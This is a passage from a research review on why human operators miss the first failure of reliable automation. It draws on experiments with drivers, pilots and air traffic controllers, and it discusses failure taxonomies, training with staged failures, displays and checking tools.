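Expectation doesn't fully account for the crashes either. Among the 55 drivers who avoided the object, 74% (about 41 people, twice the number who crashed) said they had expected the car to intervene or had not been sure. Drivers also gave their explanations and trust ratings after the event, when those who had just hit something had an obvious reason to say they had been counting on the car. The same motive could have raised their trust ratings, which would weaken the finding that only drivers with high trust crashed.

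All 76 test-track drivers had automation, so the study can't show how many would have crashed while driving themselves. A later simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with automation than without it. This supports the claim that people handle a hazard worse under automation, but not that they handle the first such hazard worse than later ones. The test-track study can't support that second claim either, because its drivers met only one hazard.

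### What counts as a failure?

Whether the test-track drivers met a "first failure" depends on whether the designer's specification or the driver's goal determines what the automation should have acted on. The Volvo worked as specified, but it did not meet the driver's goal of avoiding a collision.

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate on this question in 2024. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly, and proposed a taxonomy that van Paassen and colleagues summarise in four categories: elementary failures of single components, systemic failures in how components or functions interact, breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation, and slips or misconceptions by people and organisations.

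The *Royal Majesty* belongs in all four. A cable came loose, and the receiver and the autopilot had incompatible ways of handling invalid data. The receiver showed its warning in small letters in a room behind the main console. The cruise line had not bought the formal training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. A researcher who studies only component failures would record the loose cable but leave out most of what led from it to the accident.

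Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, objected that the taxonomy underplays design. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, raises a related problem about blame. The taxonomy counts operators' unfamiliarity with the automation due to inadequate training as a human and organisational slip. But operators may be unfamiliar with the automation because a poor interface keeps them from learning on the job how it works. Chiou suggests giving a case several labels, which would bring together the people responsible for each part of the system. This seems better than choosing one label for the *Royal Majesty*.

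Randall Mumaw, a specialist in cockpit design, places the fault more specifically in the interface. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), he argues that the job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it "performs as designed" and still causes trouble. The interface should show, among other things, the automation's current targets, whether it is nearing the limits of what it can do, and whether its data are valid. The main console on the *Royal Majesty* did not show that the GPS data had become invalid, and the test-track car gave no sign that it would not brake for the obstacle.

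This account explains both cases persuasively. It is also practical, because designers can change a display more easily than they can change how people allocate attention. It works less well where people had the information and did not use it, as with the officers, who had "SOL" and "DR" in front of them every hour. Arguably, a warning that people overlook for 33 hours is a bad warning, but if every overlooked signal counts as an interface failure, no evidence could count against the theory. Dekker and Hollnagel made much the same complaint about complacency.

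Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* goes further and places failures within a whole system of people and machines. On the evening of the grounding, the crew of a fishing boat tried to radio a cruise ship because it was in an area that such ships seldom used, but the warning never got through. An account limited to one officer and one display leaves out this chance to catch the error.

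Van Paassen and colleagues define automation as failing if it prevents operators from achieving their goals, which is probably the most useful definition for the first-failure effect. They call a failure design-induced when the equipment works as programmed but its action conflicts with those goals. Their example is a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door plug in flight. The cockpit door opened automatically when cabin pressure dropped, as its designers intended, but it blocked a lavatory door, which the designers had not foreseen.

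A definition based on goals has a drawback, because the same behaviour can be a failure for one person and not for another. A driver who knows that the car will not brake for obstacles, and plans to brake manually, does not experience a failure when the car doesn't brake. Experimenters would have to establish what each participant was relying on the automation to do before they could identify that person's first failure.

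### Inattention or a wrong mental model?

The theory extends most naturally to cases in which the operator understands the automation well enough to recognise the problem if they attended to it. A pilot who understands every autopilot mode but misses a mode change while talking on the radio is in much the same position as someone who misses a needle moving out of range. The *Royal Majesty* case also comes close to this, since the officers could read the letters they overlooked on the receiver.

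A wrong mental model is the better explanation when more looking would not have helped. The master could have compared the chart with the radar map every five minutes and found that they agreed each time. The drivers who crashed were already looking at the object. In such cases the clean record is harmful because it leaves a mistaken belief uncorrected, and this can happen even to someone with no other task.

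The two explanations also lead to different predictions about the next event. If inattention caused the miss, an operator who discovers it should check everything more for a time, then less as trust returns. If a wrong mental model caused it, the operator should handle the same situation well from then on, because the automation will behave the same way again, but should be little better prepared for a different limitation.

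An experimenter could test this by giving drivers a second event after the obstacle. Half would meet another stationary object, and the other half would meet a bend too sharp for the car's steering, a limitation they had not yet seen. If drivers handled both kinds of event better than people who had experienced no earlier event, the obstacle had probably made them more watchful. If they did better only with the second obstacle, they had probably just learned that the car does not brake for obstacles.

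## Does the effect appear among trained operators and ordinary drivers?

Much of the evidence on first failures comes from students who had learned a simulated job a day or two earlier. Professionals may catch more failures because they know what a fault looks like, their other work takes less effort, and they have more to lose by missing something. But they may also have used the same reliable system for years, which gives them more reason to stop checking it than a student would have after a two-hour session.

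### Controllers and pilots whose automation fails

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight". As they describe it, this is a proposal to let pilots choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take primary responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would manage the flow of traffic and intervene only if two aircraft got too close, so they would have to spot conflicts between aircraft they were not directing. In the simulation, an automated aid pointed out conflicts to them.

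In one experiment the aid always worked, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the other experiment the aid failed to point out one conflict. Controllers were more likely to miss this conflict with the aid than when they worked by hand, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less.

Metzger's doctoral thesis, *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (2001), reports the same pattern from three simulations with professional controllers. It also uses eye movements to explain why the controllers did worse with an unreliable aid than with none. The thesis probably covers some of the same experiments, so it is not an independent replication.

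The eye movements are good evidence that professionals can also look less at the original display when they have an aid. They don't prove that looking less caused the misses, because controllers who look at the radar less may be less careful in other ways too. The aid failed only once, so we can't use the experiment to compare first failures with later ones.

Air traffic controllers can do badly with a flawed aid even when they know about its flaws. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. With the imperfect aid, they felt more confident about working without automation, so they had presumably noticed its errors. There was also a marginal trend towards worse performance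 when the aid was prone to missing conflicts than when it was prone to false alarms.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review cites two studies of pilots. Singh and colleagues (1998) tested pilots on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery and found that they monitored automated gauges poorly, as non-pilots do. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested pilots with instrument ratings, who can fly without seeing the ground, in a more realistic flight simulator. These pilots detected fewer engine faults when an automated system monitored the engines than when they monitored the engines themselves. Both studies came from the research group behind the 1993 experiments on constant reliability. They suggest that complacency is not limited to novices, but neither compared first failures with later ones.

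### First and later surprises in the cockpit

The largest comparison of first and later events among trained people comes from 25 cockpit-simulator studies. Wickens and colleagues pooled these studies to test N-SEEV, their model of whether people notice an event. They added up the misses and the events across studies, so larger studies counted for more. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009) reported in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a companion analysis of 26 studies, that pilots missed 32% of unexpected events, although every event was clearly visible.

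Pilots missed the first unexpected event more often than later ones, but only when it happened outside the aircraft:

| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first | Missed when it came later |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |
| All events | 48% | 29% |

These results fit the first-failure theory poorly. The overall figures look like a first-failure effect, but first events on the instruments, where signs of an automation failure usually appear, were no harder to detect than later ones.

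Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots know from real flying that something is much more likely to go wrong on the instrument panel than to appear unexpectedly outside, so the first cockpit event in a simulator would surprise them less. If so, experience protects pilots from one part of the effect by teaching them what to expect, though they still missed two in five cockpit events. The result surprised Wickens and colleagues, who suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden a real effect.

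Such differences may also have exaggerated the effect for outside events. In many of the studies of first outside events, pilots had a tunnel display, which draws their eyes down into the cockpit. Pilots with the tunnel missed 55% of these events, compared with 33% for those without it. The gap between that 33% and the 23% missed for later outside events is 10 percentage points, down from 27. The gap could be somewhat larger, because the 23% may include some flights with a tunnel.

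The significance tests also overstate the evidence because they treat every event as independent, even though events from the same study share a simulator and often the same pilots. Most of the studies supplied only first events or only later ones, so comparing first events with later ones largely means comparing different experiments.

### What made pilots miss more

The tunnel display had one of the largest effects. When Hooey and colleagues counted first and later events together, pilots missed 45% of outside events with the tunnel and 22% without it. But a tunnel does not always make pilots miss more, since Iani and Wickens found that pilots with one were better at noticing a change in the weather.

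Pilots missed 36% of events outside the cockpit when they used a head-up display, which projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of them, and 27% without one. Although they were looking in the right direction, they apparently attended to the symbols rather than the view behind them, much as Duley's participants overlooked gauges that lay directly over their tracking task. The display made no significant difference for events inside the cockpit.

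Miss rates also varied with the phase of flight. Pilots missed 47% of events in cruise, 39% on approach and 20% while taxiing. They missed 50% on departure, but that figure comes from one study of eight pilots. Pilots may be more watchful near the ground, where they expect other traffic, but the events also tended to appear in different places, on the instrument panel in cruise and outside the aircraft on approach.

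Wickens and colleagues then ran N-SEEV on six of the conditions. Its predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rate in all six and within 7 in four. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.73, but with only six conditions, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. They also kept the model's 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best correlation with these same data, so the fit is encouraging but not a fully independent test.

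They also used the model to predict how pilots would cope with procedures that did not yet exist. It predicted that a single pilot who had to keep clear of other aircraft by monitoring a traffic display would miss 52% of unexpected outside events, and 83% if the pilot was also dealing with an engine failure. These predictions fit the competing-goals account, but they aren't evidence for it, because the model assumes that displays compete for attention.

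### Few of these events were automation failures

The events in the pooled studies included aircraft or radio towers in the flight path, traffic on the runway, warning lights and severe weather alerts. None of these is an automation failure. A warning light comes on when an automated system has detected a problem, so a pilot who misses it has overlooked automation that is working.

Some of the events were closer to automation failures. In a few studies, pilots had to notice a discrepancy on a cockpit instrument, which a faulty automated system could cause. The pooled studies also include a 1998 study of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues, in which the automation itself made errors. But the published miss rates do not separate these cases from the rest, so they show how often trained pilots miss surprising events in general.

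The pilots' handling of wrong instructions from air traffic control is a useful comparison because an instruction from a trusted source resembles advice from an automated aid. Hooey and colleagues report that pilots missed 69% of the errors when the instruction appeared only as text on a screen and 38% when they also heard it. Errors that took some thought to recognize were harder to catch. When a text message contained an error of this kind, for example by telling pilots to turn onto a taxiway that another aircraft was using, 85% of them missed it. They missed 54% of impossible instructions, such as one to climb to an altitude below their own.

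These figures suggest that training does not reliably lead people to question a plausible instruction. They don't show whether the first wrong instruction is harder to catch than the next one, and the controller made the errors, not a machine.

### Slow faults behind an autopilot

Automation can work correctly and still make a fault harder to notice. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 20 airline pilots flew a light twin-engine aircraft in a moving simulator. The pilots believed they were there to judge the simulator's realism. In some flights, the left engine lost all its power over a minute. In others, ice built up and slowly made the aircraft pitch up. Each pilot faced each problem twice, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. Four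 other flights helped disguise the pattern.

| | Flying by hand | With the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the engine failure | 20.8 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Average time to notice the ice | 69.8 seconds | 77.7 seconds |
| Noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Pilots noticed the engine failure just as quickly with the autopilot on as when flying by hand, apparently because the autopilot changed how they noticed it. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 saw the drop on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, only 7 did, and the other 13 felt the aircraft roll and turn. The researchers suggest that pilots who did not have to steer had more attention for the gauges. Automation can therefore help pilots monitor the instruments, at least for a while and when they have little else to do.

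The ice did not appear on any display. The autopilot compensated for it by moving the control column steadily forward, and twelve pilots noticed that movement. The other eight noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall. The eight-second difference in average detection time was not quite statistically significant. The late detections look more serious because a stall is dangerous, but whether the difference between eight late detections and two is significant depends on whether the same pilots were late both times.

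With the autopilot on, 2 of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the ice late, compared with 6 of the 7 who did not hold it. However, the pilots chose where to put their hands, and those who held the column may have been more watchful anyway.

Pilots flying by hand could also miss the ice. Two pilots seem not to have realised they were correcting for it until the aircraft began to stall. Their skill may have made the ice harder to notice, since a novice would probably have found the corrections more difficult and wondered why they were necessary.

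The autopilot never failed in this experiment, but it hid a problem by working as designed. The experiment also does not show whether pilots handled the second encounter better than the first, because van den Eijkel and colleagues varied the order to compare manual and automated flight fairly. When asked after the second encounter, only two pilots said they had recognised signs of the engine failure from the earlier flight, and only one said so of the ice. If these reports are accurate, meeting a subtle fault once taught most pilots little about what to look for.

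### Drivers over minutes and weeks

Ordinary drivers usually have no formal training in supervising automation. In *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System*, De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested how drivers responded to a single failure of a simulated automated car. Half did not retake control.

That is a larger share than the 21 of 76 drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track, but the figures measure different things, because a driver who does nothing may still avoid a crash and one who takes over may do so too late. The two experiments, which did not include a second failure, suggest that a substantial minority of drivers, and perhaps half, will leave a problem to the car when it first fails to respond.

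In the field study *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) observed 29 people for four weeks as they used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which controls the car's speed and keeps it centred in its lane. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to handle and look at something unrelated to driving, or to have both hands off the wheel, when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

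In two of the three groups, this behaviour became more common between the first and second halves of the month. In the third it was common from the start. Reagan and colleagues suggest that drivers in the third group may have spent more time on the kinds of road where the system works well. That fits the idea that people monitor a system less when it performs well, and it implies that their monitoring can decline within days.

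*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in 14 people who were new to partial automation and drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The car reminded inattentive drivers to pay attention, and if they ignored the reminders for long enough, it slowed down and locked them out of the system. Over the month, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, so they triggered more first reminders. But they learned to respond to the reminders faster, and fewer of these escalated. The group had 16 lockouts in all, and these became less frequent over time.

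These drivers had learned how the reminders worked and how long they could look away. Their faster responses don't show that they would have caught a silent failure, which comes without a reminder. If anything, a driver who waits for a reminder before paying attention has made the same mistake as the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, who relied on an alarm to warn them of GPS trouble.

The field studies also suggest that an automation's good record can lead people to take on competing goals. In the laboratory, the experimenter assigns the second task that draws attention away from the automation. Drivers choose their own second tasks, and they seem to take on more as they find that the car can manage. This may explain why Bowden and colleagues' participants left spare capacity unused, since people in a laboratory can't pick up a phone when they have little to do.

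Neither field study measured how often drivers missed an automation failure, so the link from less attention to more misses rests on other research. Drivers also choose when to switch the automation on. If they use it mainly on quiet motorways, where looking away is less risky, some of the difference in attention from manual driving is due to the road. The increase in inattention within the same mode over a few weeks is harder to explain this way, though drivers may also have changed where they used the automation.

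### What expertise changes

The studies show that skilled controllers and pilots can still miss failures in the automation that helps them do their jobs. But the participants were mostly new to the equipment. Metzger and Parasuraman gave controllers an aid designed for a way of managing traffic that did not yet exist. Only one of the 20 pilots in Delft was actively flying twin-propeller aircraft, and the cockpit was unfamiliar to all of them.

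None of these experiments therefore tests people who have used one particular system for years without seeing it fail, though the theory implies that they should be the most likely to miss its first fault. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* came close to fitting this description, but theirs is a single case.

Expertise probably helps most with recognising a fault once the operator looks at it. All 20 pilots in Delft diagnosed the engine failure, which pilots know well. Only six named ice as a likely cause of the other problem, and many suspected a jammed control or a shift in the cargo. Experience seems to help much less with unfamiliar faults, and it can't help an operator who doesn't look.

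Experts may miss fewer first events than non-experts but still miss them more often than later ones. In the NASA landing experiment, non-pilots missed 70% of first events and 50% of second ones, while the pilots in the pooled studies missed 50% of first outside events and 23% of later ones. The events and workloads differed too much for a precise comparison, but nothing in these figures suggests that training removes the gap.

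### Do simulators understate misses?

Failures happen far more often in experiments than at work. Suppose an automated monitor silently misses a fault once every 10,000 hours of use. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would encounter such a failure about once every 12 years. An experimenter who needs one result from each volunteer has to stage a failure within, say, two hours, which makes failures 5,000 times as frequent.

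Volunteers don't know the exact failure rate, but they know that simulator experiments usually involve something going wrong. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think that their pilots were probably more vigilant than they would have been in real flight. People who expect a failure should check the automation more often, so they should miss fewer failures in a simulator than at work.

The size of this bias is unknown. In the pooled studies, misses dropped by somewhere between 10 and 27 percentage points after a first event outside the cockpit, which gives a rough idea of how much expectancy can matter within a single session. Misses showed no such drop for events inside the cockpit. In the life-support experiment, a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make the first failure worse. But that session lasted two hours at most, and the field studies show that drivers' attention can keep declining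 for weeks.

Other features of simulator studies push miss rates up. Many of the pooled studies tested one pilot alone, but airliners have two. If each pilot independently missed 32% of events, both would miss only about 10%. Pilots who share displays and beliefs about them don't miss events independently, so a crew probably misses between 10% and 32%. The faults in the Delft experiment would also have set off alerts in a passenger jet.

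Experiments may also count a failure as missed when an operator at work would have noticed it late. Wickens and colleagues had planned to include accident reports in their analysis, but in nearly all the relevant reports the pilots had eventually noticed the problem. Noticing it did not always save them, so a lower miss rate in real operations would not necessarily mean safer automation.

Simulator studies probably understate the share of brief, silent failures that a lone operator misses in a system they have trusted for years. They are less likely to understate it where a second person or a separate alarm provides another chance to catch the failure. In both cases, operators miss far more failures per hour in simulators than at work, because failures are much more frequent in simulators. If operators in a simulator meet one failure every two hours and miss 40% of them, they miss one every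 five hours. If operators at work miss 80% but meet a failure only once in 10,000 hours, they miss one every 12,500 hours. A simulator's miss rate is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for estimating how many failures people will miss in service.

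## What makes a first failure easier to catch?

Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch automation failures, mostly by comparing miss rates with and without a change to the training, display or team. Under the first-failure theory, a remedy can change what operators expect of the automation, how much attention they give it, or how easily they can check it.

### Practising with failures

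If operators miss a first failure because they have never seen the automation fail, an obvious remedy is to let it fail in training, where a miss does no harm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 23 engineering students and a version of the life-support simulation. They told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid detected all ten training faults for some students and missed two of the ten for the others. Students recorded every fault they found, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so they learned of any miss by the aid that they had overlooked.

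All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more and missed the thirteenth. A student was counted as failing to catch a miss if they had not responded by the time a reading passed the outer limit of its range. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which cover 21 students at the first miss and 20 at the second.

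| Training | Failed to catch the first miss in the test | Failed to catch the second |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Warning and practice with misses | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The difference at the first miss is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few students, its true size could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percentage points. By the second miss, the students who had received only a warning did about as well as the others. They seem to have learned from a single failure during the task much of what the others had learned in training.

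This is also the best evidence that the first-failure effect extends to automation misses, since the life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues tested only wrong diagnoses. Both groups faced the same fault that the automation missed, at the same moment, but only one group had experienced such a failure before. The warned students also improved sharply from the first miss to the second. The other group did equally well on both, which suggests that the second fault was not simply easier to notice.

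By the first miss in the test, students who had practised with misses had seen the aid miss 2 of 19 faults, while the others had seen it detect all 19. Under the Bayesian calculation used for a clean record, the first group should have expected the aid to miss 3/21 of faults, or 14%, and the second group 1/21, or 5%.

Practice with misses also increased checking. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when nothing was wrong, students who had practised with misses opened 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for the others. But students who caught the first miss had not checked significantly more than those who didn't. So, as in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the data don't show that the extra checking prevented the errors.

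### Failures that nobody practised

The benefit did not extend to another kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

By then, the warned students had also experienced two misses, so this comparison could hardly have revealed a benefit from the training. The first nine faults provide better evidence because the aid had not yet missed anything in the test. The two groups did not differ in how thoroughly they verified the aid's diagnoses during these faults, opening about 60% of the necessary readings on average. Practice with misses had made students check more when the aid was silent, but not when it gave a diagnosis.

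An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found the reverse. People who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training verified its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when it showed no alert.

People seem to have judged each function by its own record. An aid that misses two faults out of ten and correctly diagnoses the other eight has a poor record of detecting faults but a perfect record of diagnosing those it detects. Judging the functions separately is sensible, but it leaves people unprepared when one that has always worked fails. In other settings distrust does spread, and Bahner and colleagues note that it did in an earlier study by Muir and Moray. Foroughi and colleagues suggested that people trust or distrust a set of automated displays as a whole. Perhaps people distinguish more readily between functions that do different jobs than between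 displays that do the same job.

A later experiment tested whether training with failures helped people a week later. Forty-five participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic repair system. Depending on their group, the system always worked, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. In a three-hour test the following week, everyone encountered both a miss and a misdiagnosis. Those who had trained with misses were very likely to accept the misdiagnosis. Across the experiment, misdiagnoses led to many more errors than misses did. The differences in trust from training disappeared during the test.

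Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. This is good advice, but instructors can stage only the failures they have thought of. Training also has to make failures much more common than they are at work. An aid that misses a fifth of all faults in training may miss one in ten thousand on the job, and trainees who learn this may stop checking. A test given a week after training is also weak evidence of how operators will behave after the aid has performed well for five years.

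Leading operators to expect failures, without staging one, can also help. Participants in the 2023 air traffic experiment caught more failures when the instructions led them to expect low reliability, and people in the 1993 experiments monitored better when reliability varied. But an employer can't honestly tell operators that a dependable system is unreliable, and few would make it less reliable to keep them alert.

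Extra practice at the job is a poor substitute for practice with failures. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice". The theory would predict this if the automation never fails during the extra practice. Operators get better at steering and managing fuel, but each hour without a fault also gives them more reason to ignore the gauges.

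The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is fair if it means that no training has eliminated the bias, but training does seem to reduce it. Students who had practised with misses failed to respond far less often when the aid was silent, though about one in five still failed to catch each later miss.

### Dividing attention better

Operators could also learn to divide their attention differently, whether or not they expect a failure. In variable-priority training, people practise all their tasks together while the instructor varies how much each one counts. For example, they might concentrate on tracking in one session and on the gauges in the next. The aim is to show them that they can shift their attention deliberately and how each shift affects their performance.

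Stasch and Mack's experiment gives some reason to think that training operators to look at the gauges more often could work, since people detected more gauge events when the instructions gave all the tasks equal priority. An operator trained to look every 20 seconds instead of every 40 would catch twice as many faults that last 10 seconds, according to the formula for catching a fault. But the extra looks would take time from steering, and they would not help if the operator looked at a faulty gauge without noticing the fault.

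To show that such training helps with first failures, an experimenter would need a comparison group that practised for just as long with fixed priorities. Otherwise, operators might monitor better only because practice had made their other tasks easier. The automation would also have to work perfectly throughout training and fail for the first time in the test, so that operators had no practice with failures.

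Another approach is to adjust operators' work when they are too busy or tired to monitor the automation well. Griffiths and colleagues found that students supervising air traffic automation missed more of its failures when their workload rose. When a student's fatigue rose one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving the next conflict the automation missed fell by a factor of 1.40. Students who were more tired than the rest of the group also did slightly worse.

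Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to such changes by rescheduling tasks or altering how much of the work it automates, but the evidence is not yet consistent enough to guide the design of such a system. In an earlier study by the same team, workload had no effect on how people handled failures, and among people who were not very tired at the start, rising fatigue was associated with faster responses. Automating more of the work when operators are overloaded could also make them slower to respond to failures, as the students with the more highly automated system were.

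### Displays for silent failures

A display can draw attention to a problem when the automation gives no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested three such displays with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The simulated car appeared to drive itself through a city. Six times, it failed without warning to deal with a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Drivers had about ten seconds to steer or brake after the first visible sign of the hazard.

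A quarter of the drivers had no special display. The others saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line showing its planned path, or both, superimposed on the road ahead. In a silent failure, the hazard had no box or the green line ran straight into it. The displays gave no warning that anything was wrong, so drivers still had to notice the missing box or see that the path made no sense.

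Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events that the paper summarises. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over. This is weak evidence against the displays, because each display had only 12 drivers, and Wang and colleagues estimated that the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

A further analysis found that the displays helped indirectly. Drivers with any of the displays rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers without one, and drivers who gave higher ratings were more likely to take over. But they gave the ratings after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian will probably report having been aware of the situation, so taking over successfully may have raised the ratings rather than the other way round.

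Of the displays, boxes around detected objects raised drivers' ratings of their awareness the most. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered these ratings, perhaps because it cluttered the view. Both displays that included the planned path raised trust, by 16 to 21 points on a scale where ratings ran from 0 to 91. Higher trust could be a disadvantage at a first failure if drivers don't also get better at seeing what the car has missed.

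Visibility and lighting made a much bigger difference. The odds of taking over were about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and about 15 times higher by day than at night. A display that showed drivers the hazard itself might therefore help more than one that showed what the car had detected, but it would need a sensor that did not fail along with the car's own detection system.

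None of the six events was a driver's first failure, because every driver had already experienced a silent failure in the practice drive. The practice may have taught drivers what a missing box looked like, which a new owner would have to work out alone. Wang and colleagues also did not give drivers a competing task, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a missing box while doing something else.

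### Noticing and then hesitating

Operators who suspect a failure need some way to confirm it. Bowden, Long and Loft (2024), in *Reducing the Costs of Automation Failure by Providing Voluntary Automation Checking Tools*, gave people an optional tool, a line showing range and bearing, for checking automation that managed conflicts between aircraft. People with the tool intervened sooner when the automation failed, but some delay remained. Bowden, Long and Loft suggest that people noticed the conflict and then took time to decide whether to trust the tool, which indicated a conflict, or the automation, which indicated none.

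Such hesitation can be reasonable, because evidence against a reliable automated system may be wrong. Suppose a controller without a checking tool supervises 100,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10,000 are on course to conflict. The automation resolves 99% of the conflicts and misses the other 100. The controller can recognise 90% of real conflicts by eye, but also mistakes 10% of harmless pairs for conflicts. Among the pairs the automation has left alone, the controller will think they see a conflict in 90 real cases and 9,000 harmless ones, so they will be right only about 1% of the time.

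Suppose the controller has a checking tool that confirms 99% of real conflicts and wrongly confirms only 0.1% of harmless pairs. It will confirm about 89 of the 90 real conflicts and 9 of the 9,000 harmless pairs. When the controller and the tool agree that there is a conflict, they will be right about 91% of the time. An accurate tool therefore makes it reasonable to overrule the automation, even though the controller's eyesight alone did not. But if the tool wrongly confirmed 10% of harmless pairs, they would be right only about 9% of the time, so a controller who doesn't know how accurate the tool is has reason to hesitate.

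The numbers are invented, and a controller might sensibly act on a 1% chance of a collision if changing an aircraft's altitude causes little disruption. But the example shows that noticing alone can't fully explain first failures. In the causal chain, a clean record does harm because operators stop looking, but in this example it does harm even if they look constantly, because the better the automation's record, the more likely it is that an apparent failure is a mistake by the operator or the tool. Discovering a first failure would then speed up the response to the next one by making operators more willing to believe what they see, even if they didn't look more often.

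In other experiments, some people apparently saw the problem but did not act on it. Many of the drivers on the Swedish test track seem to have seen the obstacle and waited for the car to brake. In the life-support experiment, one student opened all the necessary readings and could recall what they showed, but followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as discounting contradictory information.

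The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Suppose a fault lasts until someone deals with it. An operator who looks every 40 seconds will find it after 20 seconds on average, and if they then hesitate for 15 seconds, they will respond after 35. Training them to look twice as often would reduce this to 25 seconds, while a tool that removed the hesitation would reduce it to 20. If a driver is already looking at the obstacle, only the hesitation can be reduced.

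Response times alone don't show whether people noticed a fault late or hesitated before acting on it. An experimenter could use an eye tracker to measure how long people take to look at a fault and how long they then take to act. This would not be conclusive, because people may look at a fault without recognising it. Asking them straight afterwards what they saw, as Reichenbach and colleagues did, would help.

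Operators who have stopped checking the automation also have no reason to open an optional tool for checking it. The tool should therefore help most with failures that operators already suspect, and least with those that the original theory describes.

### When the highlighting fails too

Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested a form of checking that people did not have to request. Their 192 participants supervised simulated air traffic with one or both of two kinds of automation. The lower-degree automation highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close together, and left participants to decide what to do. The higher-degree automation resolved conflicts by itself. The automation failed once for every participant.

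The table compares the miss rates with that of people who had only the automation that resolved conflicts.

| Automation provided | What failed | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

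When the highlighting worked, people missed the other system's failure less often and detected it 23.6 seconds faster. The highlighting may have drawn their eyes to the aircraft or given them a second opinion that reduced hesitation, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

When the highlighting failed, people missed the conflict more often than if they had never had highlighting. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to show them where to look. Participants probably paid little attention to a pair of aircraft that was not highlighted.

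Whether adding highlighting is worthwhile depends on how often the two systems fail together. If r is the chance that the highlighting also fails when the other system fails, the average change in the miss rate, in percentage points, is:

−8(1 − r) + 15r

This is zero when r is 8/23, or about 35%. Below that, the highlighting reduces misses on average. The threshold is a rough guide, because a difference of 8 points represents only about four people if the four groups were of equal size. It also assumes that people react to failed highlighting as they did in the experiment. After years of reliable highlighting, they might look even less at unmarked aircraft.

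Two systems that seem separate may often fail together. If both use the same radar data, an error in the data could stop one from resolving a conflict and the other from highlighting it. Designers who want the highlighting to serve as a check should therefore give it separate data and software where possible.

The result for highlighting alone doesn't fit the lumberjack idea, which predicts that a higher degree of automation does more harm when it fails. In this experiment, people missed far more failures of the lower-degree automation. Griffiths and colleagues used similar highlighting and conflict-resolving systems, but each failed six times, and they found no significant difference between the systems in how many of the conflicts missed by the automation people resolved. Perhaps highlighting is especially misleading the first time it fails, and people then learn to look at the aircraft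 it leaves out. A direct test would compare the first failure with later ones in the same experiment.

### A second person

Many workplaces have two people monitor the same system so that one can catch what the other misses. The benefit depends partly on whether people monitor just as carefully when someone else is monitoring too.

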